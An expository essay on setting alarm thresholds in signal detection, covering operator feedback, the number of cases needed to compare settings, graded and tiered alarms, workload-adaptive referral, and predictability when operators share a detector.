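Results are less consistent when people get feedback only after positive decisions. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared this partial feedback with full feedback, given after every decision. When the base rate of events was 50% or 80%, people with partial feedback made fewer positive decisions, perhaps because they were overconfident about their negative ones, which got no feedback. At a base rate of 20%, they made about as many positive decisions as people with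 full feedback, but took longer to reach that level. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (2018) used a task representing passenger screening, in which people with partial feedback learned the truth only about passengers they searched. At a base rate of 10%, they searched more passengers than people with full feedback did, which the paper describes as a more exploratory strategy.

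One-sided feedback therefore doesn't always push thresholds up, and the exceptions come from the lowest base rates tested, which are closest to those of real alarms. These experiments also concern people's own judgements, where searching one more passenger is an easy way to learn. The user of an alarm can learn in a similar way by lowering the threshold for a week and checking the extra alarms, or by checking a random sample of cases that raised no alarm. Both take time that a busy operator may not have.

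Hearing about misses can make people more willing to raise an alarm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched for cancers. Those falsely told they were doing badly missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed. An organisation that tells its operators only about misses could therefore bias them as much as one that never reports misses.

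Delay may weaken learning as well. *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) reports that students learning where to draw the line between, for example, thick and thin bars needed more trials when feedback came after 3.5 seconds than when it came after half a second. The result is fragile, because the difference disappears if the analysis includes the students excluded as outliers. It also concerns a quick perceptual habit, whereas a nurse who reads an incident report a week after a miss can still think about what it implies for the setting.

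*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes public health data reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day. When the alerts were uninteresting, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or the thresholds were wrong, and they went back to inspecting the data by hand. Tuning the thresholds to match what reviewers expected often meant that the alerts caught only the kinds of anomaly they already knew about.

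### How many cases it takes to compare two settings

Now give the operator perfect feedback and ask how long it would take to learn from it. The operator runs the detector at one threshold, then at another, and compares the average harm per case. A false alarm counts as 1, a miss as 20 and a correct outcome as 0. With m for the share of events missed and f for the share of non-events that cause a false alarm, the running example gives

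mean harm per case = 20 × 0.05 × m + 0.95 × f

mean of the squared harm = 400 × 0.05 × m + 0.95 × f

The variance, which measures how much the harm varies from case to case, is the second quantity minus the square of the first.

| Threshold | m | f | Mean harm per case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.309 | 0.3599 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.3094 | 3.23 |
| 1.2 | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.3212 | 4.24 |
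| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.5216 | 9.75 |

If the operator sees n cases at each setting, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is the square root of (sum of the variances)/n. A common standard is that the true difference should be at least two standard errors, in which case luck would put the two settings in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. That requires

n = 4 × (sum of the variances) / (difference between the means)²

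For thresholds of 1.0 and 1.2, this is 4 × 7.47 / 0.0118², or about 215,000 cases at each setting. For 0.5 and 2.0, it is 4 × 11.25 / 0.1617², or about 1,700.

Counting total errors gives the same answer. Over 215,000 cases, the higher of the two close settings adds about 572 misses, equivalent to 11,440 false alarms, and avoids about 8,900 false alarms. It is therefore worse by the equivalent of about 2,540 false alarms. Chance alone gives this difference a standard error of about 1,270, half its size. The comparison needs so many cases because misses are rare and each counts as much as 20 false alarms, so a few more or fewer by chance can hide the effect of the setting. At 1,000 cases a day, it would take seven months at each threshold, and the base rate would have to stay the same throughout.

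The task is easier if the organisation has kept the detector's readings and knows what happened in each case, because it can then work out what both settings would have done with the same cases. Only the cases between the two thresholds then matter, and about 32,000 are enough to tell 1.0 from 1.2. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes this approach for alarms about business processes that are likely to go wrong. The method picks the threshold with the lowest cost on a log of past cases, kept separate from the cases that trained the predictor.

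The log has to show whether anything was wrong when no alarm sounded. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports an analysis of over 150,000 hours of readings from hospital wards, in which lowering the limit for a low blood oxygen alarm from 88% to 80% would have reduced the number of alarms by 88%. Anyone can calculate that reduction from the readings alone, but to count the patients in trouble whom the lower limit would have missed, someone has to establish which patients were in trouble.

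The comparison is also very uncertain when there are few confirmed events, however many hours of readings there are. The *Thresholding User Guide* from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, recommends plotting the value of each threshold with a band of uncertainty around it. It gives the example of a test with four positive and four negative cases, where nobody can be very certain of the result.

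### How little a small mistake costs

In the same example, telling a setting of 1.0 from one of 1.2 takes so many cases because the two are almost equally good. The difference in harm is equivalent to 12 false alarms per 1,000 cases, or about 4%, so an operator who never discovers it loses very little.

Harm stays within about 10% of its minimum at any threshold from 0.6 to 1.3. If a miss is actually as bad as 20 false alarms, an operator who thinks it is as bad as 10 or 40 causes only about 9% more harm than the minimum.

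An operator who knows the formula, the detector's d′ and the costs needs far less data than one who learns by trial and error. An estimate of the base rate from 1,000 cases with known outcomes will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. For estimates in that range, the formula gives a threshold between 0.85 and 1.14, and the extra harm is at most about 2%.

Meyer and Sheridan are therefore right that users often can't find the best setting, but users of a detector like this one may still be able to find an adequate one. To do that, they need to avoid gross errors, such as setting the threshold at 2.0 when it should be 1.0.

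The detector raises about 261 false alarms per 1,000 cases at a threshold of 0.6, but only 92 at 1.3. The calculation rates the two settings as nearly equal, yet an operator would find them very different to work with and might start ignoring alarms at the lower threshold.

The other situation is a detector for rare events. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is an event and that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The best threshold is still about 1.0, but an operator comparing average harm now needs about 104,000 cases at each setting to tell 0.5 from 2.0. The number of cases is so large because events are rare and each comparison of 0.5 with 2.0 needs roughly 90 to 100 of them at each threshold. A control-room operator may not see that many real emergencies in a career, so even a badly set threshold could go unnoticed.

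### Who answers for the setting

According to Gadala and colleagues, Meyer and Sheridan observe that user-adjustable thresholds let organisations pass responsibility for certain failures to users, for better or for worse.

Operator control over the alarm threshold may help when the operator knows something about the situation that nobody else does and has a reason to act on it carefully. It makes things worse when the manufacturer gives no guidance, the employer keeps no record of events, and the investigators of a miss find that a particular nurse changed the limit that morning. Their file would not show the false alarms that the change prevented.

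Fear of blame can change where an operator sets the threshold. If an operator in the running example fears an inquiry and treats a miss as being as bad as 200 false alarms, the best setting for that operator is −0.18. The detector then raises 542 false alarms per 1,000 cases, and the real harm is 556 instead of 309. An operator who isn't held accountable but has to check every alarm has an incentive to raise the threshold.

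An organisation can avoid some of this by dividing the decision according to who knows what. Managers would state how bad a miss is and supply the base rate, the manufacturer would supply error rates, and operators would adjust the setting within a stated range and note the reason. The organisation would then be responsible for a miss at a permitted setting. Gadala and colleagues similarly recommend testing each alerting tool on real users and tasks and turning the results into guidelines, such as a trucking company's rules for setting its drivers' collision warnings.

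### When the operator knows best

Operators are most useful when something has changed and they are the first to know. They can adjust the threshold without knowing the base rate or the costs, as long as the old setting was right and they can judge the size of the change. By the formula for the best threshold, a change that multiplies β* by r moves the threshold by (ln r)/d′. In the running example, if misses become twice as bad, the threshold should fall by 0.35. If a rescue team hears that a missing person was last seen in the valley it is searching, and this makes the odds of an event four times as high, the threshold should fall by 0.69.

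In an example from Botzer and colleagues, a quality control team might want a lower threshold after damaged products have reached customers, because another such incident would hurt the company's reputation more than the last one did. The team may know this well before anyone revises the official figures for the cost of a miss. It still has to lower the threshold far enough, and the production-line students did not adjust theirs enough when costs changed.

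In intensive care, the most important thing to know is often the individual patient's condition. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* found that nurses, in consultation with physicians, adjusted alarm limits to that condition to avoid unnecessary alarms. This reason addresses false alarms but not misses, so the physician's view of what the monitor might now miss is an important part of the consultation.

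The person on the spot also knows about local sources of false alarms, such as steam or cooking smoke. Suppose steam raises the readings of all non-events in the running example by one standard deviation and leaves those of events unchanged. The detector's d′ falls from 2 to 1, and the best threshold rises from 0.97 to 1.45. Raising the threshold to match reduces the harm from 637 to 601 per 1,000 cases, a reduction of 36. If the operator forgets to lower it again once the air has cleared, the harm is 361 per 1,000 cases instead of 309, an increase of 52. Moving the detector away from the steam, where possible, would bring the harm back to 309 without a change of threshold.

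## Graded alarms and thresholds adjusted by the machine

An operator who controls a single threshold has to set it before the cases arrive, usually without the records needed to choose well. Some designs make that choice matter less. A graded alarm shows how likely an event is and lets the operator decide each time whether to act. In a tiered system, a second detector checks the alarms from a low-threshold detector. An adaptive system adjusts the threshold, or which cases it passes to a person, to suit that person's workload or skill.

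### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm has two or more thresholds on the same evidence. Suppose the detector in the running example sounds an alarm above 2.0, gives a caution between 1.0 and 2.0, and otherwise stays silent.

| Level | Cases (of 1,000) | Events among them | Chance of an event | Act if a miss is as bad as 5 needless responses? | Act if it is as bad as 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
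| Alarm | 47 | 25 | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| Caution | 146 | 17 | 12% | No | Yes |
| Silence | 807 | 8 | 1% | No | No |

The same device suits both kinds of operator. If a miss is as bad as 5 needless responses, responding only to alarms causes harm equal to 147 needless responses, compared with 190 for an ordinary alarm set at 1.0. If a miss is as bad as 20, responding to cautions as well causes harm equal to 309, compared with 522 for an ordinary alarm set at 2.0. When the relative harm of a miss changes, operators can change which signals they respond to without adjusting the device.

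To do this, they need to know how likely an event is at each level. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested which figures help. Sixty people steadied a simulated swarm of drones while using an imperfect detector to look for threats in the drones' photographs. Those who knew either the detector's predictive values or its overall share of correct answers used it more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate. A graded alarm gives something close to a predictive value for each case. But a label that is accurate in one place can be wrong where events are rarer. If 0.5% of cases were events instead of 5%, the chance of an event after a caution would be about 1% instead of 12%, and neither operator in the table should act on the caution.

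Extra levels also help an operator who can look at the evidence. In the running example, where a miss is as bad as 20 needless responses, the harm is 296 for an ideal operator with a d′ of 1 and an ordinary alarm set at 1.0. With a three-level alarm whose thresholds are at 0.5 and 1.5, the harm falls to 274. If the operator could see the detector's exact reading, it would fall to 257, so one extra level provides more than half of the possible reduction.

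Extra alarm levels don't help an operator who has no other evidence and for whom the consequences of false alarms and misses never change, if the threshold is already right. The operator can only act or not act, and so will act only when the alarm level is above some point. An ordinary alarm with its threshold at that point would work just as well.

### What the experiments found

Experiments with operators who can't check the alarm agree with this. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while deciding which containers of its product to repair. Of the containers, 30% were faulty, and the students could judge them only by the alarm. Every version of the alarm had a d′ of 1.7 and the same lowest threshold, and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

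| Alarm | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with the graded alarms made fewer needless repairs but missed just as many faults. The penalties help to explain the improvement. A miss and a needless repair carried the same penalty, so students should have acted only on alerts that were more likely right than wrong. The two-level alarm's threshold was too low for those penalties. Always obeying it would have led to about 40 errors per 100 containers, compared with 30 for ignoring it completely. The extra levels in the graded alarms let students ignore the weakest alerts.

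A higher threshold on an ordinary alarm should have the same effect, and *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) confirmed this by adding a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold to the comparison. Students' d′ was higher with this alarm or the four-level one than with the lenient two-level alarm. Students also missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm. The detector itself missed more faults at that setting, but students more than made up for this by acting on its alarms instead of ignoring some of them.

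Extra alarm levels have often brought no clear benefit when people can check for themselves. In the earlier experiments with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe also tried a graded alert, whose middle level was an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic". Overall, pilots detected conflicts no more accurately with the graded alert. In the experiment with the higher threshold, their average tracking error was 282 with the graded alert and 265 with the ordinary one. The graded alert also slowed some of their responses when tracking was difficult.

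The middle level was not very informative. It marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, just on either side of the limit for a conflict. About half of those encounters were conflicts, roughly the same share as among all encounters, so the alert left pilots as uncertain as before about the cases that were hardest to judge by eye. Such a level can still be useful, because removing the doubtful cases makes the other two levels more accurate, but the operator must then be able to resolve them.

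The position of the thresholds might therefore matter more than their number. Swanson (2010) tested this in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, with 115 students who searched for an abnormal shape among simulated cells. All the detectors had a d′ of 2. One always gave a verdict and was right 84% of the time. Three others gave a neutral message when the evidence fell between two thresholds, which were 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 standard deviations apart. As the gap widened, these detectors gave verdicts on fewer trials (82%, 64% and 47%), but the verdicts were right more often (90%, 94% and 96%). Students did better with a detector than without one. Neither the distance between the thresholds nor the choice between graded and ordinary detectors made a significant difference, although the thesis's title implies that threshold placement did.

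With 23 students in each group, Swanson's experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit, and theory gives no reason to expect a large one. In the running example, an ideal operator with a well-set two-level detector does almost as well as is possible with any number of levels.

Graded alarms have done better where the ordinary alarm gives many false alarms. In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009), 100 students flew a simulated drone and used an automated aid to decide when to deploy weapons. Their decisions were most accurate when the aid was prone to false alarms and its alarm was graded. The chemical plant results would suggest the same, since a low threshold produces many weak alerts that are worth separating from the strong ones.

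Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that a graded alarm may do harm when the detector is very good. Graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of subway passengers' bags, 30% of which contained one. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and each student used both a two-level and a four-level alarm. With the two-level alarm, the students' d′ exceeded the system's by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. With the four-level alarm and the 90% system, their average d′ was 1.87, below the system's 2.56. They could have matched the system by treating "danger" and "warning" as yes and the other two messages as no, so overruling it lowered their accuracy.

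The difference between the two alarms was statistically significant only at the 90% confidence level, and each group had just six students. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, taking this as a sign that he hadn't understood or followed the instructions. This rule is awkward because the study's main finding is that a whole group had a lower d′ than the system.

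### Detectors that check other detectors

A tiered system uses a cheap detector with a low threshold to select cases for a stricter or more expensive one. The system raises an alarm only if both detectors do. If their errors are independent, its rates are

hit rate = h₁ × h₂

false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

where h₁ and f₁ are the first detector's rates and h₂ and f₂ are the second's. Both products are smaller than either factor. But multiplying a hit rate by 0.98 barely changes it, while multiplying a false alarm rate by 0.04 nearly eliminates the false alarms.

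Cazares adds a second scanner to the imaginary cargo example. It examines only the 590 items that the first scanner flagged, and flags 88 of the 90 bombs and 20 of the 500 harmless items among them. The hit rate for all bombs falls from 90% to 88%, but the share of alarms that are correct rises from 15% to 81%. The ten bombs that the first scanner missed still go onto the aircraft, however good the second scanner is, because it never examines them.

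Most of the improvement comes from the higher share of bombs among the items that reach the second scanner, about 15% compared with 1% of the original cargo. Even a second scanner no better than the first would flag 81 bombs and 25 harmless items if its errors were independent of the first scanner's, so 76% of its alarms would be correct. But an identical scanner would probably mistake the same harmless objects for bombs. If it flagged all 590 items again, only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

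The running example shows how correlated errors reduce the gain. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 passes its alarms to a second detector with a threshold of 1.0, both have a d′ of 2, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The correlation in the table is between the two detectors' readings within events and within non-events.

| Arrangement | Misses (of 50 events) | False alarms (of 950 non-events) | Harm, in false alarms |
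|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, threshold 1.0 | 8 | 151 | 309 |
| Two detectors, independent errors | 11 | 47 | 261 |
| Two detectors, correlation 0.5 | 10 | 93 | 286 |
| Two detectors, identical readings | 8 | 151 | 309 |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two detectors' readings halves the gain. If the readings are identical, there is no gain, because every case above the second detector's threshold of 1.0 is also above the first's threshold of 0.5, so the first detector has no effect on the result. A tiered system therefore needs detectors that fail for different reasons, such as one that responds to an object's shape and one that detects traces of explosive. Buying a more accurate second detector that measures the same thing as the first may help less than its test results suggest.

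A system with a second detector still requires a choice of threshold. If the detectors' errors are independent, lowering the second detector's threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the harm from 261 to 220 when a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, but increases it from 100 to 123 when a miss is as bad as only 5.

A person can also be the second stage. Zhou tested a mode that hid every image the system judged safe, so students had to check only the flagged ones. With the 70% system, this mode would be expected to hide 9 of every 30 forbidden items, and students gave it their lowest ratings for faith in the system. With the 90% system, it would be expected to hide 3 of every 30, and students rated it above both alarms on every measure of trust. Only one of those differences in trust was statistically significant.

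### Systems that adjust to the operator

When a person is the second stage, accuracy depends on how many cases that person receives. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, designed a system that takes this into account. It examines a batch of cases, estimates the probability p that each is an event, decides most of them itself and refers the rest to an operator. For each case, it calculates

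gain from referral = expected harm if the system decides − expected harm if the operator decides

In the experiment with people, a miss counted as a harm of 12 and a false alarm as 8. If the system decides, the expected harm is the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p). If the operator decides, it is 12p times the operator's miss rate plus 8(1 − p) times the operator's false alarm rate. (The general formula also allows for a cost per referral.) Both of the operator's error rates tend to rise with the number of referrals. For each possible number of referrals, the system therefore ranks the cases by their gain from referral and adds up the gains of that many cases from the top of the list. It then chooses the number with the largest total.

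An operator who followed the experiment's instructions perfectly would miss 13% of events and raise false alarms on 4.6% of non-events. For a case with a 40% chance of being an event, the expected harm is 4.8 if the system decides and about 0.8 if this operator does, so the system should refer the case. For a case with a 2% chance, the expected harm is 0.24 if the system decides and 0.39 if the operator does, so the system should keep it. In effect, the system has two thresholds and refers the uncertain cases between them. The distance between the thresholds changes with the batch and the operator's workload.

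In simulations, Kaza and colleagues first compared their method with a "blind" policy, which refers a fixed number of randomly chosen cases. Their method had at least 15% lower costs in all 25 sets of conditions. But a policy that also referred a fixed number of cases, but chose the most useful ones, did almost as well. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting the operator's workload. The researchers expect workload adjustment to matter more where the best number of referrals varies more between batches.

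They then tested the method with people, who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. Eighteen participants provided the error rates at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. Another 14 worked under both the blind policy and the new method, with 12 batches of 30 objects. The blind policy referred 7 objects from each batch, and the new method rarely referred more than 9. The total penalty for errors was significantly lower with the new method. The experiment didn't include the policy of referring a fixed number of well-chosen cases, so it can't show whether adjusting the workload helped these participants.

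The measured accuracy also fell partly because participants ran out of time. They took about 12 seconds per object, so they could finish roughly ten in a round, and the system labelled the rest more or less at random. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the objects, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. In a workplace, staff who fall behind would still be doing the job, and their error rates at high loads may be much worse.

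*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) proposes adjusting the alarm threshold to the operator's brain activity, recorded through electrodes on the scalp as an electroencephalogram (EEG). The system would lower its threshold if the EEG indicated that the operator was poor at recognising hazards. The researchers recorded EEGs from 70 construction workers who judged whether photographs of building sites showed a hazard. They sorted the workers into high, medium and low performers, and trained a neural network to identify a worker's group from the EEG. It identified the correct group about 70% of the time for electrical hazards and unprotected edges and 66% for unstable structures, compared with 33% by chance.

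The experiment included no alarm, so it doesn't show that adjusting a threshold in this way would help anyone. The three groups were also based on each worker's accuracy over the whole session, so the result suggests that an EEG can distinguish better inspectors from worse ones, which a short test with known answers could also do. Continuous monitoring would be most useful for detecting when a good inspector stops paying attention, which is a harder problem.

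Lowering the threshold for a weak operator may also be the wrong adjustment. It makes sense if the operator would otherwise overlook hazards that the alarm doesn't report. But a weak operator is also worse at rejecting false alarms, which can be a reason to raise the threshold, as the running example showed when the two errors were equally bad. In the spell-checking experiment, the better threshold for the weaker editors depended on how difficult the passage was. Adjusting the threshold automatically therefore requires evidence about which effect is larger for the task. A threshold that moves by itself may also be harder for the operator to predict.

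### Who supplies the costs

All of these designs still need someone to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

| Design | Who supplies the costs | When |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustable threshold | The operator | At each change of setting |
| Graded alarm | The designer, in placing the levels, and the operator, in responding to them | In advance and at each alert |
| Tiered detection | Whoever sets the two thresholds | Usually before use |
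| Workload-dependent referral | The designer, as numbers in a formula | Before use |
| EEG-based adjustment | Not specified in the proposal | |

A graded alarm gives operators the most freedom to weigh how bad each kind of error would be, but they may respond only to the probability of an event. The chemical plant students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow warnings, which was right because a miss and a needless repair were equally bad. About six of those 33 warnings would have been real. If a miss had been as bad as 20 needless repairs, ignoring the warnings would have done as much harm as about 120 needless repairs while avoiding only 27. Nobody tested whether the students would have responded differently in that case, but the production-line students described earlier barely adjusted their thresholds when the penalties changed. A label such as "possible" or "warning" can also make a required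 response seem optional.

For tiered detection, Cazares leaves it to programme managers, who may never operate the scanners, to decide whether ten missed bombs are acceptable and whether the second scanner is worth its price. They can weigh a bombing against the cost of inspections better than a guard can, but they may not know how a particular shift or cargo differs from the average.

Kaza and colleagues' system requires an explicit number for each harm it weighs, which makes these numbers easy to inspect and change, but the participants never learned what they were. If each miss did twice as much harm, 24 instead of 12, the case with a 2% chance of being an event would have an expected harm of 0.48 if the system decided it and 0.42 if the operator did. The system should then refer the case to the operator instead of deciding it. It could recalculate this at once, but only after someone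 who knew that misses had become worse entered the new number.

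## Threshold control as directability, and its effect on predictability

When someone changes a detector's threshold, every later alarm or silence means something different for everyone who relies on the detector. The calculations so far mostly concerned one operator who knew the setting. On a hospital ward or in a control room, several people may share a detector, and some may not know that a colleague has adjusted it. In research on human-machine teams, directability is how far one team member can influence what another does, and predictability is how well one member can foresee what another will do. A threshold control makes the detector more directable for its user but can make it less predictable for colleagues.

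### Where the principles come from

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers should build observability and directability into automation from the start. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next, and directability lets them redirect it when they recognise a need to intervene.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, make predictability a requirement of its own. To coordinate, they write, people must agree to cooperate, be able to predict and direct each other's actions, and maintain a stock of shared knowledge and assumptions. Skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. Klein and colleagues define directability as the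 capacity to assess and modify others' actions as conditions and priorities change. They ask the same of machines, and also want machines to make their states, intentions and changes obvious.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into three requirements for people and robots that work together. Observability means that each member makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to the others. Predictability means that others can rely on a member's actions when they plan their own. Directability means that members can direct one another, through commands or through subtler influences such as warnings. By this definition, an alarm lets a machine direct a person, and a threshold control lets the person decide how readily the machine does so.

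Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the ways team members depend on one another, rather than maximising or minimising each. They caution that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They also note that meeting one need can create another. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, an alarm frees an operator from watching the instruments, but the operator then needs a way to control when it sounds. If the operator can adjust the threshold, colleagues need a way to find out how the operator has set it.

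The researchers used their method in a competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, and one task was to pick up a hose. Their team recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay, but the robot couldn't check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and see each action before it happened. The operator could then foresee a failure but could only respond by abandoning the script and recording a new one, so the team also let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition's five hose runs, the operator ran 50 scripts, half of them without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time. The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, although the teams differed in too many ways for this to be strong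 evidence for the method.

Seeing the robot's next action was of limited use until the operator could change it. Users of a threshold control, by contrast, can change the setting but often can't predict its effect.

### What a threshold control directs

Klein and colleagues note that designers often add an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a set level, so that people know when automation is in trouble. They object that a rigid threshold, which takes no account of the situation, will typically be crossed too early or too late. An adjustable threshold partly solves this problem, because an operator who knows the situation can move it. But moving it to reduce false alarms still increases misses, and vice versa.

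Other controls can make a machine more accurate by giving it information it lacks. The robot in the competition couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in the camera picture and dragged it back into line whenever the robot's estimate of its own position drifted. The operator made 34 such corrections in the five runs. An operator who sees steam drifting past a smoke detector can't use a threshold control to pass on that information, only to make the detector less responsive to both steam and smoke.

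Even this limited control is useful only to an operator who can foresee the effect of a change. The effect of lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation, for example, depends on the current setting.

| Change of threshold | Extra alarms per 1,000 cases | Extra events caught |
|---|---|---|
| From 2.0 to 1.5 | 51 | 10 |
| From 1.0 to 0.5 | 147 | 5 |

An operator who knows only that "down" means more alarms can't tell these two changes apart. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020), a position paper, argues that giving users control over an AI model may be dangerous if they don't properly understand how it works. To control a threshold, the operator needs to know only the present setting and what the next one would do, not how the detector works.

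### A change that nobody mentions at handover

Suppose a night operator raises the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 because another task has become urgent, and goes home without mentioning the change. The day operator believes the threshold is still 1.0.

| | What the day operator expects (1.0) | What the detector does (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 1,000 cases | 193 | 47 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 22% | 54% |
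| Share of silent cases that hide an event | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Events that set off no alarm (of 50) | 8 | 25 |

The day operator will take alarms less seriously than they deserve and be too confident when the detector is silent. How much this matters depends on what else the operator can see. For the ideal operator described earlier, who also looks at the evidence, the change raises the harm from 296 needless responses per 1,000 cases to 417 if the operator knows about it and 476 if not. A note in the handover book would have prevented about a third of the extra harm, and the rest comes from the setting itself.

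Not telling the day operator about a change also loses part of the benefit when the new setting is better. If the night operator had instead lowered the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0, the harm would have fallen from 417 to 296 with an informed day operator, but only to 342 with an uninformed one.

An operator whose only evidence is the alarm may lose nothing by not knowing the threshold setting. If a miss is as bad as 20 needless responses, the operator should respond to every alarm, and only to alarms, at both settings. But if a miss is only as bad as three needless responses, the operator should act when the chance of an event is above 25%, which means ignoring every alarm at 1.0 and responding to every alarm at 2.0. A day operator who keeps ignoring alarms at 2.0 does harm equal to 150 needless responses per 1,000 cases, compared with 97 for one who responds to them.

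The day operator might notice that something has changed. At a threshold of 1.0, about four alarms should sound in every 20 cases, and the chance of none is only 1.4%. At 2.0, that chance is 38%. A long quiet spell is therefore a good clue for someone who knows how often the alarm normally sounds and thinks to count. But it could also mean that the steam has cleared or the detector has broken.

Changing the threshold may also affect people who never touch the detector. Suppose a control room passes every alarm to a response crew, and an operator lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 to catch 17 more events. The crew's calls rise from 47 to 193 per 1,000 cases. If the crew can answer only 60 calls and can't tell which are real, it will reach about 13 events, compared with 25 before. The operator's hit rate has improved, but the crew had planned its staffing for roughly the same number of calls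 as before.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

A user adjusts adaptable automation, while adaptive automation adjusts itself. An operator who changes an adaptable threshold knows that it has changed, but an adaptive threshold may change without anyone knowing. However, adaptive automation doesn't need the operator's attention. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (Thropp et al.) notes that when the operator is too busy to make a change or doesn't realise that one is needed, it may be better to let the system decide.

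Klein and colleagues warn that making machines more able to adapt may also make them less predictable. The more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to it, because the changes are confusing. This worry is plausible for any machine that changes its behaviour without notice. With alarm thresholds, however, an operator might want to predict both when the alarm will sound and how likely an event is once it has sounded, and making one easier to predict can make the other harder.

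Suppose the detector in the running example is set to 0.97, the best threshold when a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the base rate is 5%. If the base rate then rises to 20%, an adaptive system that tracks it correctly would lower the threshold to about 0.20.

| | Base rate 5%, threshold 0.97 | Base rate 20%, threshold still 0.97 | Base rate 20%, threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 1,000 cases | 199 | 302 | 531 |
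| Share of alarms that are right | 21% | 56% | 36% |
| Share of silent cases that hide an event | 1.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

The fixed threshold is easier to predict in the first sense, since the same reading always sets off the alarm. But the adaptive threshold keeps the meaning of alarms and silence steadier. The alarm sounds when the chance of an event exceeds 1 in 21, whatever the base rate, and an operator has to learn that rule only once. However, an operator who doesn't know why the alarm has begun to sound in more than half of all cases might conclude that it is faulty.

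This advantage disappears if the system adjusts to something else, such as the operator's workload or the number of alarms. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The crew learns of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits, and may take over too late. An adaptive threshold could similarly hide trouble. Suppose steam raises the readings of all non-events by one standard deviation, and the system is designed to keep alarms at 199 per 1,000 cases. The system then raises the threshold from 0.97 to 1.91. The operator hears as many alarms as before, but only 27 are real instead of 42, and misses rise from 8 to 23. With a fixed threshold, a sharp rise in false alarms would have alerted the operator to the steam.

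### Whether having a choice improves performance

Researchers have also let operators choose other features of automation, such as how much the machine does or when it gives advice. These experiments test the general claim that people work better with a machine when they can direct it, although they don't test threshold control specifically.

Thropp and colleagues had students distinguish short lines and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. Thirty-six students could switch between four levels of automation whenever they liked. At the lowest they worked alone, and at the highest the machine decided and they had three seconds to veto each decision. In a second experiment, 32 other students had to stay at either the highest level or one at which they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the machine's. The students without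 a choice of level had a higher average d′, at 2.84 versus 2.16 for tones and 1.37 versus 1.14 for lines.

Those figures probably exaggerate the difference. The averages for students who had a choice include answers they gave before the machine's advice, while those for the others include only final answers. The researchers also didn't test the difference between the two experiments statistically. A comparison within the second experiment is more reliable. Students at the highest level had a d′ of 2.27, compared with 1.77 at the lower one. The students who had a choice spent only 30% of their time at the highest level with one task and 41% with two, so they may have done worse simply because they chose less effective levels. Switching may also have taken some of their attention, as the researchers suggest. Always accepting the machine's decisions would have given a d′ of about 2.56, so using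 the veto lowered the scores of even the students at the highest level.

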